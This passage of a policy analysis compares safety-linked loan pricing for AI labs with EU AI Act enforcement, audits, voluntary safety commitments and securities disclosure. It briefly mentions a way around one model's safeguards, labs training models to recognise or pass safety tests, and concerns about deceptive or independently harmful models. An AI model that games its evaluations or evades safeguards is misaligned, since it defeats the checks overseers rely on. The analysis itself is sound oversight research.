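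In June a different department, Commerce, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it thought the company's safeguards were too weak. It had learned of a way around Fable 5's restrictions. Anthropic considered the weakness minor, but it complied by switching both models off for all its customers, before investors had put any price on the problem. The responses Asianet Newsable collected came from small investors on a trading forum, who mostly discussed the company's expected profit and a possible listing.

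## How pricing compares with regulation, audits and voluntary commitments

A regulator can take a dangerous model off the market, while a lender can only make it more expensive to build. A law can also cover harm to outsiders and apply to every lab that sells in a country, so a well-enforced law would restrain labs more than safety-linked pricing could. But the laws covering frontier labs are new, and the European Union, which has some of the strongest powers, has so far mostly asked questions. Pricing looks more useful alongside the other tools than as a substitute for them.

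| Tool | Harms it covers | Largest penalty | How fast it acts | Which labs it binds | How a lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-linked pricing | Losses the backer expects to bear | Millions a year on a loan, up to about $1 billion through a guarantee | At each financing or release | Those that accept it | Train models to pass the test, or borrow elsewhere |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to the public | 3% of a year's revenue, or loss of the EU market | Weeks for questions, longer for a fine | Those that sell in the EU | Withhold information |
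| Audits | Whatever the auditor may examine | None by themselves | Before a release | Those that agree, unless a law requires it | Limit the auditor's access |
| Voluntary commitments | Whatever the lab chooses | Damage to its reputation | Immediately | Those that make them | Rewrite the promise |
| Securities disclosure | Investors' losses | Potentially billions of dollars | Often years | Mainly listed companies | Give broad warnings |

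### What the European Union can do to a lab

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lenders have little reason to price most of that harm into their loans.

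The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model and order the developer to fix it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab can turn down a lender whose questions it doesn't want to answer, but it can be fined for refusing to let the Commission test a model.

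The limit on a fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion, so a fine decided in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the limit for 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

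In the earlier example, delaying a model for a month cost a lab $550 million, so even a lab certain to get the $138 million fine would save money by releasing on time. With a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, the delay would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of that fine by about 37 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a new regulator. Either fine is much larger than the $18 million a year that a lab might save on a loan. But a loan contract can adjust the interest rate automatically, while the Commission must present its findings and hear the lab's reply before it can impose a fine, which a court can then reduce or cancel.

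The largest companies can face larger fines under the EU AI Act because the limit depends on the whole group's turnover, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*. Google's search advertising revenue would therefore count as well as its AI revenue. A group with $400 billion in revenue could face a fine of $12 billion.

Losing the European market could be worse than a fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a single payment. Suppose Anthropic earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and kept half of that after the cost of serving customers. At its third-quarter pace, each month out of the EU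 would cost it about $565 million, slightly more than the month's delay.

### What regulators have done so far

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. The requests appear to have led to no fines by early December.

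The AI Office still relies on labs and their staff to tell it about problems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The office now has an anonymous channel for engineers and contractors to report violations. A lender could ask for a similar channel but could not offer the same legal protection.

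Political pressure could discourage the Commission from using its powers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Anthropic, by contrast, warns investors that governments could enforce rules selectively against it because of its public positions on AI, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

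The US government has acted faster than the EU. The Commerce Department's order in June led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the department lifted its export restrictions on them by the end of the month. A lender that reviews its interest rate once a year would not have changed it before the restrictions ended. But when officials can issue and withdraw an order so quickly, labs have little idea what they must do to avoid the next one.

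California's SB 53 makes labs keep some of their own promises. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, as METR notes in its comparison of safety policies. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A lab can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. This could give lenders better incident data, because a lab that hid an incident would be breaking the law as well as its loan contract.

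Private groups are also trying to use existing law. In November, four nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco, seeking a court order rather than compensation, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An order could protect outsiders even from harm that a lab could not afford to pay for, but the plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

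The advantage of a law over even a very large interest penalty is that a cautious lab's rivals must follow it too. Meta has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, but the AI Act still applies to it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* presents an economic model of ordinary accidents, not catastrophes, in which a minimum safety standard raises spending on safety whether it applies to the AI provider or to its business customers. Strict standards also reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The paper contrasts its result on safety spending with a simpler model by Laufer and colleagues, in which a weak standard can make AI less safe.

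### What auditors can see and whether they can stop a release

An auditor who tests only a finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. For example, the nonprofits allege in their complaint that OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face break-in until days later. Someone with continuous access to the test records might have noticed it sooner.

Embedded evaluators are attractive because they work inside a lab but are not its employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will keep this commitment. How much the evaluators learn will depend on whether they can examine unreleased models, training records and incidents that staff have not yet reported to management.

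Who pays the auditors also matters. Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors in the same way, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

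Lenders could pay into a similar fund, which would assign reviewers to labs. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but these reviews would be harder to reproduce because two experts may disagree about whether a model is behaving deceptively. The Gujarat audits were also backed by a regulator that could close a factory for breaking the rules.

Auditors of AI labs generally have no such power behind them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic tells investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will get them right. An evaluator can advise against a release, and can warn the public if the contract permits it, but has no publicly known right to stop the release. A lender or supplier could add financial pressure by withholding the next stage of financing until the lab had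 dealt with the evaluator's findings.

### Why labs can abandon voluntary commitments

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. It removed the promise in February 2026. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic will now pause only if it is at the frontier and there is a material risk of catastrophe.

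According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), Anthropic's explanation was that some safety measures may be difficult or impossible without collective action by the industry. This argument is reasonable, since a lab that pauses alone may only give the lead to a less careful rival. But if every lab adopted the same two conditions, labs that were behind would never have to pause, however dangerous their models became. The leader could also avoid pausing by arguing that its rivals had caught up.

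Anthropic has replaced its old promise with published safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The company also said it would publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and allow for outside review. Those reports could be useful to a lender, but nobody outside Anthropic can make it meet the goals.

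Anthropic had made such a change before. In 2023 it promised to define each level of safety precautions before its models reached the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level precautions in May 2025, it had not fully defined the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the earlier approach and that its current policy set out which capabilities would require the fourth level.

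Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 although it had already dropped its pledge to pause, so a weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean weaker conduct. But lenders, customers and rivals cannot count on it to do the same again. A loan contract would be more dependable in this respect, because Anthropic could not rewrite it without the lender's consent.

Promises also vary between companies. In December 2025, before Anthropic's change, METR found that all but three of the twelve published safety policies, those of Magic, Cohere and Nvidia, included conditions for halting a release. In the White House accord of September 2026, an attempt at a common standard, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored it would risk only public criticism.

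### What a listed lab has to tell investors

A company listed on an American stock exchange must describe the main risks to its business and must not mislead investors about anything important. Once it decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, it normally has four business days to report it. But that rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so it wouldn't necessarily apply if one of the company's models broke into another organization's systems.

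Anthropic is fairly frank about some dangers in its prospectus. CBS News reports that the company warns new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that flaws in one model could pass to the models it helps build. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Investors can't learn from these warnings how likely such harm is or how Anthropic's precautions compare with its rivals'.

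The website The State of AI expected Anthropic to describe catastrophic risks mainly in terms of lawsuits, regulation and reputation, arguing that securities law assumes the worst outcome for investors is losing money. That is close to thezvi's view of the finished document, which he thinks mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

Investors can sue a company that misleads them. Those who bought shares in the public offering have the strongest case because they do not have to prove that Anthropic misled them on purpose. If the shares fell from $83 to $60 because the prospectus had left out a serious safety failure, compensation on the roughly 980 million shares in the offering could reach $22.5 billion, about 15 times the maximum EU fine for 2027. The actual amount would probably be much smaller, since some buyers would have sold before the fall and Anthropic could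 argue that other news had caused it. People who buy on the stock market and cannot trace their shares to the offering generally have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also take action.

These lawsuits can take years. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' data, and it did not tell investors. Its parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the investors' claims. The settlement compensated shareholders, not the affected users. The victims of an AI accident would have no claim under securities law unless they owned the lab's shares.

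Securities law punishes a lab for misleading investors about danger, but not for creating it. A lab could accurately describe a reckless plan to investors, release the model and still comply with securities law. OpenAI will avoid most of the disclosure duties of a public company until it lists its shares, although the law against defrauding investors also covers private share sales.

### How the tools could work together

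Safety-linked pricing needs a metric that the lab doesn't control, and an auditor with legal access to the lab's records could supply one. The auditor needs someone to act on the findings. For example, a lender could charge an extra 25 basis points, or $90 million a year on $36 billion of debt, until the lab fixed a problem the auditor had found. This would give the lab a reason to fix it quickly. To avoid rewarding an auditor who overlooks problems, someone other than the lab should choose the auditor, and the lab should pay the higher rate if it restricts the auditor's access.

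Securities law could make the metric more reliable. If a listed lab published an audit result to get a cheaper loan and the result was false, investors could sue the lab for misleading them. The lab might then lose billions of dollars over a false report that saved it $90 million.

Laws that make harm expensive would give lenders a reason to care about safety results, but only if the expense could affect repayment. The largest EU fine for 2027, about $1.5 billion, is roughly 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September 2026, so a lender could reasonably ignore it. But if Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing that market would cost about $13.6 billion a year at the third-quarter pace, nearly a fifth of the computing bills due over the following year. A lender who thought a poor audit made an order to leave that market more likely would want a higher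 rate even without a safety clause. Liability for harm to outsiders would strengthen this effect.

A lender could also tie the interest rate to an official order to correct or withdraw a model, so that a lab could not lower its rate just by training the model to recognise a test. But orders will be rare and may come only after the harm. Regulators might also hesitate to issue one if it would make tens of billions of dollars of debt more expensive or cause a supplier to withdraw its guarantee. A modest, temporary rate increase would be less likely to discourage regulators than a clause that let lenders demand full repayment.

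### Whether private pricing could displace regulation

One danger is that politicians will see banks and investors charging for AI risk and decide that new laws are unnecessary. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 makes a similar complaint about the labs' calls to slow down. Four plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing not to compete, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit*. One plaintiff, the lawyer Cheyenne Hunt, says the agreement gave House leaders an excuse to adjourn without passing binding rules. Her allegation concerns an agreement between labs rather than pricing by investors or banks, and it doesn't show that the House would otherwise have passed a law.

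There is better evidence that a weak measure can reduce support for a strong one. In experiments by David Hagmann and colleagues, people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a small measure that automatically enrolled households in green energy. Safety-linked loans could have the same effect if banks advertised them as a solution to AI risk.

But the effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the small measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Lenders could likewise publish how much money depends on a lab's safety. Few lawmakers would mistake a charge of $18 million a year for effective regulation of a company that earns about $180 million a day.

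Supporters of pricing also have a reason to want regulation, because pricing works better when audits are compulsory and labs pay for the harm they cause. But a lab's lenders may do less to support regulation than the car insurers who lobbied for airbags, since a law that slows releases could reduce the revenue that repays their loans. Broadcom and Nvidia have even more reason to resist such a law, because they sell labs the equipment for building the next model.
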